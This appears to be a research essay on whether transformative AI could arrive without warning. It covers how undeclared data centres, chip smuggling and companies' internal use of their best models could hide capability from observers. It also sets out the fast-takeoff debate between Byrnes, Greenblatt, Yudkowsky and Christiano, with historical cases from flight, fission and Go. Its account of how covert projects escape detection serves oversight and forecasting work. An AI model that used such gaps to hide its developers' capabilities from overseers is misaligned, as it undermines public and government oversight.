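Some of the best evidence comes from studies of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how difficult it would be to find an undeclared data centre. It measures the data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

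| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could notice | If nobody hides it | If somebody does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost impossible to distinguish | Harder still |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish | Harder still |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection |
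| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but still possible |

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single publicly available study, in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help because other businesses also use large, steady amounts of power. For example, the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

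A state could also divide its project among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. They consider it feasible, though not trivial, to supply them covertly with hundreds of megawatts. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that training across many small sites is becoming more successful, which makes inspections less likely to find it.

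For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit, though a high one, on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

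Trade records can narrow this down, but slowly, because large imports can be visible for years before anybody establishes who ultimately controls them. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, described 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which is only about 450 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with opaque ownership, is a much larger uncertainty. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, or about 150,000 chips at the same price.

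None of this makes a hidden project likely to win. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. They say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. One percent of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000, so their argument holds only if the secret project needs roughly as much computing power as its rivals. It would not apply to a small project with a much more efficient method.

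A state that tried to compete by spending more would be far easier to notice. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents. If the chips used as much power as H100s, they would need around 27,000 megawatts. The government would struggle to hide construction on that scale, even though it might keep the results secret.

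### The building and what happens inside it

A company can conceal how it uses its own best model without hiding the data centre, because people can know that the building exists without knowing what its computers are doing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it and how much. Epoch AI also misses some sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power.

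Satellite images are much better at showing how construction of a data centre is going than at showing whether its chips are used to serve customers or to design the next model. SynMax, a company that interprets geographical data, used them to estimate that about 40 percent of US AI data-centre projects might be behind schedule, according to the newsletter *Anthropic’s claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on permits and company publications. Observers can therefore follow physical investment without trusting what developers say about their plans.

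The mechanisms therefore hide different things:

| Mechanism | Revenue | Capability | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation and slow adoption | Hidden in the industries affected | Mostly visible through tests and trials | Visible |
| Delay between prototype and product | Hidden until release, recently for months | Hidden unless the developer demonstrates it | Mostly visible |
| Internal use | Hidden for the company's own work | Hidden unless the developer discloses it or somebody leaks | Visible in total, but not by purpose |
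| Covert state project | Absent | Hidden | Visible if very large |

Regulation doesn't hide revenue or capability if enough unregulated customers are willing to buy. A prototype that takes six months to reach customers shortens the warning by six months, which matters most if progress is already very fast. Internal use is a more serious problem for anyone watching company accounts, because it can conceal capability without reducing sales. A company might sell last year's model to millions of customers while using this year's model for its own research. Its revenue would rise every quarter, and outsiders could correctly conclude from the accounts that AI was valuable, but they would have little idea how close the company was to something much more powerful.

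## Could a small project with a different approach get there first?

The difficulty of building a large data centre in secret helps provide warning only if the decisive system needs one. A group with a much more efficient method could work in an ordinary office. Its research would add almost nothing to the industry's revenue or investment, which could both keep rising because of language models while the group came closer to finishing.

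Such a project would be following a niche approach, one that receives a very small share of the AI field's money and attention. Yudkowsky described a project that is visible to everyone but whose importance hardly anybody recognises. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, described one so small that outsiders would have little to notice.

### A secret amid a trillion dollars of research

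In 2021 Yudkowsky used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could know but few do. If the key path to transformative AI is a secret, somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million, even while the world spent $1 trillion on other AI research. Even if the founders advertised their project, an analyst adding up AI investment would have no reason to pick it out, because it would receive only about a thousandth of the money.

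Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how such a project could get ahead. Yudkowsky thought that the components of AlphaFold 2 probably had precedents scattered around the field, and that only DeepMind knew how to put them together. On this view, a project's secret could be its skill at combining existing ideas as well as a new idea. He also thought AI in general could improve smoothly while one specialised and especially important use improved suddenly.

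Christiano agreed that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little on them, but he separately predicted that people would be spending heavily on all the relevant ones. In his view, a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory enters a field where an individual programmer had written the best program, and even then it takes a few years. He accepted that a newcomer could overtake the leaders by improving faster, but he expected that newcomers would usually enter while their systems were still slightly worse than existing ones.

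Christiano's prediction holds only if investors either know which technologies are relevant or fund a great many. In a boom, they can afford to fund many. Out of $1 trillion, they could give $100 million to each of 1,000 neglected ideas and have $900 billion left. They would then miss Yudkowsky's secret only if it wasn't among those ideas, or if $100 million was too little to show that it worked.

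### A brain in a box

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever companies add to them. By superintelligent he means able to figure things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. He expects superintelligence to come instead from "brain-like" AI, which would use a learning algorithm that shares the key ingredients of human intelligence. Researchers might copy this algorithm from the brain or reinvent it. He says the essay doesn't argue for his premise about language models, so a reader who rejects it can reject most of what follows.

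Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. Like Yudkowsky, he also points to how little evolution separates us from chimpanzees and how much humans have since invented with the same brain. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and if one were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does.

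Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI to human level. He also estimates that the training would take a thousandth of the computing that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in 23 days at full speed. Byrnes expects roughly the same, with researchers using something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Ten H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power of the smallest data centres that researchers have reliably recognised in satellite images.

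He also expects that once the approach does anything impressive, developers will need only zero to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence. By his account, the same gap takes millions of person-years of work in AI 2027, a well-known forecast scenario. Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years, which would cost $15 million at $500,000 per person per year.

Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which gives them powerful abilities quickly, but Byrnes thinks it also keeps them near the level of existing human knowledge. Brain-like AI would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could stop it from surpassing humans would probably have stopped it earlier, before it impressed anyone. Once it reached human level, its developers could give it more neurons,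 run it faster, and copy it. He thinks it would go from impressive to superintelligent in two years or less, and wouldn't rule out both happening in the same week of a single training run.

None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. In most stories of a fast takeoff, effort rises sharply because AI joins the research. Byrnes instead expects recalcitrance to drop because researchers have found a better algorithm. If effort stays at 10 units and recalcitrance falls from 10 to 0.1, progress becomes a hundred times faster while humans still do all the work. Doubts about runaway self-improvement are therefore only weak objections to his view.

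Byrnes doesn't expect the developers to sell the system before it is superintelligent. Because training would be so cheap, they wouldn't need revenue from customers to pay for chips, and an engineer could make the AI much better in the week it would take to work on a product. They would also need time to understand what they had built, and might hold it back for safety or ethical reasons. He doubts they would use it much even internally. He says some early version might earn money in robotics, but he expects nothing like the economic upheaval Christiano forecasts.

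### Four conditions

For a niche project to arrive without warning from revenue or investment, four things have to be true:

1. The path lies outside the class of technology that investors are funding.
2. It is cheap enough to escape notice.
3. The project gets from unimpressive to decisive before others copy it.
4. The established companies don't find the path first.

Yudkowsky's billion-dollar project meets the second condition only in a loose sense, because people would notice the company and miss its importance.

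The probabilities below are made up, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | A doubter | A believer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the funded class | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cheap enough to escape notice | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Decisive before others copy it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Incumbents don't find it first | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All four | about 2% | about 27% |

The believer's answer is about twelve times the doubter's, although their figures for each condition don't look wildly different. Adopting the believer's figures for cheapness and speed alone would raise the doubter's answer from 2 to 12 percent, while adopting those for the other two conditions alone would raise it only to 5 percent. Two people could therefore agree that language models are a dead end and still disagree widely about how likely a small project is to surprise everyone.

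The four conditions also tend to hold together, so estimating their probabilities separately and multiplying them understates the chance of Byrnes's scenario. For example, a simple core of intelligence would make the path both cheap and quick. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that such a core exists, and that each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding if it does and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Each condition then has a 45 percent chance overall, and multiplying the four gives 4 percent. The actual chance that all four hold is 17 percent.

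### What the brain is evidence for

Several people who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the cortex works so differently from existing AI. One cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and has written that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter added that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, had matched it without substantially beating it, which would make sense if they all shared a bottleneck and most of the gains came from scale. Another commenter replied that the whole approach might cause the bottleneck, so a different approach might avoid it.

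A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures deeper in the brain, thought that the cortex did roughly the same type of thing as a transformer and that AI lacked any equivalent of the deeper regions. If so, general AI would look like a language model with extra parts attached, and investment in language models would be going to about the right place.

The brain is good evidence that an efficient general learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that people will find it before they reach transformative AI in some other way. Byrnes compares the search to that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to find for many decades despite a $1 million prize, though the proof may turn out to be elegant. This explains how a well-funded field could have missed a simple idea, but it also suggests that the field could keep missing it. In 2025 Byrnes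 estimated, without much confidence, that superintelligence was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Companies will spend that time improving the systems he considers a dead end.

### What new ideas cost

Much of the measurable evidence concerns how little computing it can take to develop new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that developers used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the total computing that went into developing each one and the speed of the hardware. Half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to either eight H100 GPUs or the amount of computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

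Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the computing they required doubled every year. The computing used to train notable models grew faster, rising 4.1-fold a year according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If both trends ran for five years, the computing needed for an innovation would rise 32-fold and the computing used for a notable model about 1,160-fold. New ideas would then need more computing than before, but a much smaller share of what the leading companies use.

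So Byrnes is probably right that a small group can invent something important. But Barnett counted innovations without weighing them by importance, and the half that needed little computing may not have produced half the progress. The innovations were also improvements to language models, so the computing they needed is weak evidence of what it would take to develop a replacement.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt that an invention will look impressive while it is still being tested on a small budget. It presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for handling sequences, to transformers. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more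 as the amount of computing grows.

Suppose a new method saves nothing in a small experiment, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. At a million times the original scale, it would do the work of 64 times as much computing. A group with ten chips might invent the method, test it, see no benefit and move on. If the group suspected that the method improved with scale, it would have to find somebody with a large cluster, and it would no longer be a small, unknown project. This is a problem for Byrnes's version but much less of one for Yudkowsky's, because a billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each, which is enough to test whether the advantage grows.

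Byrnes's answer, in a note he added in July 2026, is that the usual story, in which language models improve through a long tail of algorithmic advances, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to the models' dependence on data and computing, which he thinks brain-like AI would not share. If two changes really did supply most of the gains, progress was rather lumpy, which supports his claim that the usual story is misleading. It doesn't support his claim about data and computing. Both changes also came from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, which were not neglected outsiders.

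### From unimpressive to decisive

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that people would have a poor version of brain-like AI before a good one, and that the poor version would first work on a very large cluster. He expected somebody to automate big chunks of AI research with it more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the early version with language models, improving existing products and increasing their sales.

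Byrnes had anticipated part of this, arguing that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new approach do impressive things but keeps it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't think of one, but Greenblatt suggested inefficiency. To match top experts, the first systems might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and he thought closing that gap would take a while.

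One estimate in the discussion put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. A thousand lifetimes would therefore cost roughly $200 million at 2025 prices and might cost $30 million at 2030 prices. The 2025 cost is too high for a project run from a basement, but it is well within the budget of the billion-dollar project that Yudkowsky imagined. So even if Greenblatt's objection is completely right, it does not refute the older form of the argument.

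Another critic argued that the bottleneck could be finding all the parts of the brain's algorithm. Evolution works by small steps and keeps what is useful at each one, so the critic thought the algorithm should consist of parts that are each useful on their own. If there are 20 of them (a number the critic made up), researchers might find a few, get a weak or very expensive general AI, and then spend a long time looking for the rest. Byrnes replied that a brain-like AI with parts missing wouldn't do anything that language models couldn't already do, so it wouldn't count as impressive, and his 30 person-years start only once the AI is impressive.

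This reply defends his claim, but it concedes that the AI could improve gradually for many years before it can compete with language models. Customers would see none of that progress, but a specialist who tested the partial systems without comparing them to language models might see much of it.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thought developers could train a brain-like system on enormous amounts of human data, which would make it useful earlier and its progress smoother. Byrnes imagined a smart person, Alice, with a module in her brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation. He thought it would hinder her, because she learns more by noticing that she doesn't understand Bob and asking him what he means. Greenblatt answered that developers only need to find some way of using human data, which needn't be the way the brain learns. That seems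 a fair point, since developers would have a strong incentive to look for one.

They even drew different lessons from Go. Greenblatt noted that in one training run AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40, using less than three times as much computing. He warned that comparing times within a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing if the developers choose the best settings at each level. That is a climb from about 2 standard deviations above the human median to about 7.5. For AI that is matching top humans more generally, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, the same climb would take about 38,000 times as much.

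At the rate seen in Go, a project that starts with ten H100s and keeps its training runs the same length would need 300 to 3,000 chips, which a small company could rent. At the slower rate, it would need 380,000, which only a very large company or a government could supply. Byrnes's scenario therefore requires progress through the human range to be closer to the rate in Go than to the rate Greenblatt expects, unless better algorithms can replace the extra chips.

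Greenblatt put a chance of perhaps 3 percent on a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents going from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. An earlier essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, also treats a takeoff within days or hours as improbable. But Byrnes allows for a takeoff of up to two years, which would still be a serious problem for anyone relying on company accounts for warning. Greenblatt was more open to broader kinds of surprise, giving about a 10 percent chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated that possibility.

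### Would the large companies take it over?

A small group that shows promising results soon grows, because investors give it money, and rivals try to copy it. Byrnes thinks the people most likely to find the new approach are researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code, which established companies could read. A company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 copies of a ten-chip experiment at once, so if it recognised the idea's promise, it would probably overtake the inventors within weeks.

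The companies' own AI might also find the approach first. Byrnes disagreed in 2025 because he expected language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research by August 2026 is some evidence against that expectation. Byrnes also said he wasn't sure he cared who found the new approach, because he was mainly worried about what would happen afterwards.

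He has a point about warning. If Google discovers a cheap method and goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in six months, its revenue will have been enormous for years, and nobody could have used it to predict the date. Without the fourth condition, the figures in the table become about 5 percent for the doubter and about 39 percent for the believer. These are the chances each would give that the decisive method comes as a surprise, whoever has it.

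### Choosing the class afterwards

Christiano says that crowded fields progress smoothly and that leaps happen in neglected ones. Critics object that anyone can make a field look crowded or neglected by redrawing its boundaries. If a company of 12 people builds the decisive system with a method nobody else had tried, a defender of Christiano can say that the company was alone in its field, so his theory allowed for a leap. If OpenAI builds it, the defender can say that AI was a crowded field, as predicted. Similarly, the Wright brothers had few rivals in heavier-than-air flight but many in flight generally, if one counts balloons and airships. Yudkowsky's side can also redraw the field to make it look neglected, because every new system contains something on which nobody had previously spent $100 million.

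Progress in a broad field looks smoother partly because averaging hides jumps in individual areas. If AI consists of 100 equally valuable lines of research and one becomes ten times as valuable, the total rises by only 9 percent. That small rise is not reassuring if the one line is enough to change the world. By some measures, the Manhattan Project was a rather small jump in military technology when averaged over all its branches.

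Christiano suggests tracking performance on a task that people care about, such as making money, regardless of the method used. He says new approaches usually start out worse than old ones, and in important areas people notice and invest well before the new approach catches up. An observer can then plot the performance of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Suppose the established method scores 100 and improves by 10 percent a year, while the newcomer scores 5 and doubles every year. The newcomer catches up after about five years, or about 16 months if it improves tenfold every year. But if Byrnes is right that brain-like AI will be useless for such tasks until it is nearly finished, observers will have no progress to plot for it until then.

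Forecasters could also prevent redrawing by listing the funded approaches in advance. They might include every line of research that receives at least 1 percent of AI investment, which would be $10 billion out of $1 trillion, and agree that Christiano is wrong if the decisive method isn't on the list. Yudkowsky's billion-dollar secret would then clearly count against Christiano. Greenblatt considers a hybrid plausible, in which somebody attaches a new learning algorithm to a language model. Both sides could claim the hybrid, so the forecasters would also have to agree beforehand on how to count it. For anyone who wants a warning, it should count as a new approach if adding the algorithm makes the system decisive, because sales of the language model would not have shown when somebody would find the algorithm.

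## In past technologies, did money come before the breakthrough?

Christiano and Yudkowsky draw on different examples from the history of technology. According to Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano prefers to cite the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and world output, while Yudkowsky prefers Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis" and points out that there are enough things to compare AI with to get any result. Examples chosen by the debaters can show who was spending, who was earning, and how long each invention took to matter, but not how often inventions arrive unfunded.

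### Flight

In 1898 the US War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person, and the Smithsonian added about $20,000. Langley was a reasonable choice, because his unmanned steam-powered model had flown more than half a mile two years earlier. His team built an excellent engine of about 52 horsepower, but the full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower that their bicycle shop's mechanic had built. They had spent less than $1,000 of their own money and had concentrated on controlling the aircraft and testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

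So the better-funded project failed, and one with about a seventieth of its budget succeeded. Earlier aircraft had earned almost nothing, although the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal sold a few gliders in the 1890s. Five people watched the Wrights' first flights. The War Department turned the brothers away in 1905 and didn't order an aircraft from them until 1908.

But the longest flight on that first day covered only 852 feet. Armies began using aircraft in large numbers in 1914, and most American airlines depended on mail contracts until the DC-3 of 1936, which could make money from passengers alone. When Yudkowsky cited the Wright Flyer in the follow-up discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that people had to make it much better before it was important. He thought that flight became more like an industry as they improved it, and that so few people had worked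 on early aircraft for reasons closely connected to how little the aircraft mattered. An official who ignored aircraft in 1903 still had about ten years to notice them before they mattered in a war.

### Fission

Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938. In early 1940 the US government put $6,000 into experiments on a chain reaction. The first reactor, the pile in Chicago, went critical in December 1942 and produced half a watt. By then the Army was buying land in Tennessee for uranium plants. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. More than 90 percent of it went to building factories and producing the material for the bombs.

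Money did come before the breakthrough in the Manhattan Project, but it was all investment. Reactors and nuclear weapons had earned no revenue by then, and power stations began selling nuclear electricity to the public only in the 1950s. The investment was also secret. Christiano estimated that the project took only a couple of percent of munitions spending, so somebody tracking the total would probably have missed it. One outsider, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, did notice in 1942 because papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

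The nuclear bomb had its effect far more quickly than the aeroplane did. Three weeks after the first test, the United States destroyed Hiroshima. For about a thousand years before that, explosives had roughly half to twice the power of TNT for the same weight. One of the first nuclear bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure.

Christiano thinks the most extreme plausible case for AI would resemble the atomic bomb, with somebody spending $100 billion on a chance of a decisive advantage. He also thought it would have taken a few more years, and a few tens of billions of dollars more, before the bomb significantly improved destruction per dollar. Grace likewise found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though her estimates are very uncertain. Yudkowsky replied that there must be some graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual. He has a point, because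 a country without the bomb would have been in danger whatever the bomb's cost per unit of destruction.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin needed very little money to start. One or more people using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in October 2008 and started the network in January 2009. Others had already tried to sell digital cash. DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998. E-gold's customers were moving about $2 billion a year by 2006, shortly before prosecutors charged its owners. Wei Dai's b-money and Nick Szabo's bit gold were more like Bitcoin, but nobody had turned either into a working currency.

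Yudkowsky is therefore right that nobody was running a slightly worse Bitcoin a year earlier. But the early Bitcoin was, in effect, the weaker predecessor of the later one. It had hardly any transactions in its first year, and in May 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. All the bitcoins in existence were worth about $1 billion in 2013 and $1 trillion in 2021, and the price was public almost throughout. Investors who missed the invention had years to notice its growth, though many who noticed still didn't believe in it.

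### Why did Go programs improve so suddenly?

DeepMind had a wealthy owner before its breakthrough in Go. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Computer Go was a much smaller field, in which one programmer had written most of Zen, a leading program. Christiano attributes the jump in playing strength to a large laboratory entering this neglected field. DeepMind put far more engineering into its AlphaGo prototype than anyone had previously put into a Go program, and he didn't find the prototype's win surprising.

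He also doubted that the jump was as large as people remembered. Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a fixed step in playing strength, each year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, roughly in line with that trend, and extra computing accounted for one of those stones.

AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human games, was much further ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano put it 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted something for better hardware and for the way DeepMind had measured the gain, and settled on about 10 years, up from the five or six he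 had estimated at the start of that day's discussion. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen handicap stones as the measure in hindsight to make the result look predictable, but Christiano's graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Chess supports Christiano's explanation. Programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go, and the ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out, as Grace notes. But this is only one comparison, and the ratings may not yet have shown the full effect of neural networks.

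Yudkowsky accepted that investment in Go was thin, but said the same was true of a great many important advances. In his September 2021 conversation with Christiano, he compared the Wright Flyer with all spending on better ways to travel, and the first atomic pile with all military spending on research. He argued that the key thing to fund was usually outside the well-explored centre, and that advances happen "where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Many companies were paying for better software, but only one team of about 15 people, using Google's computers, was trying to build something like AlphaGo.

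Christiano replied the following week that you can't infer how much effort went into Go from spending on software in general. For the analogy to work, he said, people would have to neglect the problem of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would be much stranger than neglecting a board game. This is a good answer if developers know which research leads to such an advantage, but they may not. The War Department wanted a working aircraft and funded Langley, whose piloted aircraft failed.

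### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 received heavy investment but had almost no sales. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, while it was developing the system, and Google's parent company covered the loss. Specialists were watching the field very closely and had tested protein-prediction programs in a competition every two years since 1994. The first AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won by a huge margin in 2020.

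AlphaFold 2 had a weaker predecessor two years earlier that everyone in the field knew about, but an investor would have learned nothing from its revenue. Commercial use came later. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that DeepMind's founder set up in 2021 to design drugs, announced deals with two drug companies in January 2024 that brought it $82.5 million up front. Christiano said in 2021 that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was pretty small. As an estimate of revenue, that guess was reasonable for several years.

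### AlexNet and the transformer

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. They had trained it for about six days on two graphics cards made for gaming. The best error rate in the contest had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16 percent. At the previous year's pace, that drop would have taken about four years, though that pace is based on only two results. Google bought the researchers' three-person company the next year for a reported $44 million.

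AlexNet had a predecessor that made money. In the late 1990s, banks used a smaller network of the same general kind to read perhaps a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. This fits Christiano's expectation that a slightly useful version comes first. But nobody could have predicted from the cheque-reading market that the same method would take over image recognition in 2012.

The transformer came from a much richer place. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017 as a better way to translate text. Google's translation service already used an older kind of neural network. Training their largest model took eight chips three and a half days. The model improved translation, but not enormously. Christiano said in 2021 that transformers helped significantly with the tasks of the day, but were not a huge jump compared with making models bigger. He said he had only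 one good graph in mind, and noted that transformers appeared before people began testing models on the tasks where transformers help most.

That last remark also supports Yudkowsky. He said it wouldn't much contradict his view if the decisive technology began with no big jump on existing tasks, then improved much faster on tasks that few people were paying attention to. The transformer did something like this, although it wasn't sudden for investors. ChatGPT appeared more than five years after the paper that introduced the transformer, and training GPT-4 took nearly a million times as much computing as training the largest model of 2017.

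### A survey of sudden jumps

To avoid relying on favourite examples, Grace and her colleagues looked for sudden progress in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct (AI Impacts, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining two points a year. If it now scores 800, it has made 100 years' progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke an established trend and wasn't an odd point in patchy data.

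They found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all 14, since one event can affect several trends. Besides nuclear weapons, these events include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile.

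AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, then chose measures partly because they looked likely to contain jumps and partly because data existed. Their result therefore doesn't show that a third of all technologies jump. They regard it as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, although they could also have missed some jumps because they did not examine every trend over its whole history.

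Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had undergone a big jump, and guessed that about a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8 percent of the sample. His sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgements are rougher because he mostly based them on each technology's Wikipedia article. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the items on his list and found jumps in three.

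The type of measure that jumped matters for a question about money. AI Impacts distinguished single features of a product, such as a ship's size, from its overall value after costs. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Only three trends measured overall value, and none of them jumped, though Grace warns that such trends are hard to measure. A developer can make one feature jump by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

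This is decent evidence for Christiano, whose forecast is about value. Yudkowsky can answer that three trends are very few.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how a jump can be predictable. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been improving in speed and range for 16 years, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Ship speeds gave no warning of the jump, but an observer could have estimated its date from the progress of aircraft. A commenter on Sempere's essay made a similar complaint about the whole exercise, arguing that it hardly matters that a few specialists saw a smooth curve if everybody else was surprised.

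The ten-year threshold is also too high to settle the dispute about AI. A jump of four years wouldn't appear in AI Impacts' figures, but it would use up most of a five-year warning. Another commenter imagined a secret US project that spent $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Even that ten-thousand-fold increase would have put the project just under four years ahead, because AI training was already growing so fast.

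### When the money came and the result did not

Anyone who treats investment as a warning sign of transformative AI needs to consider how often people invest large sums and no breakthrough follows, though Christiano doesn't claim that large spending always leads to transformative AI.

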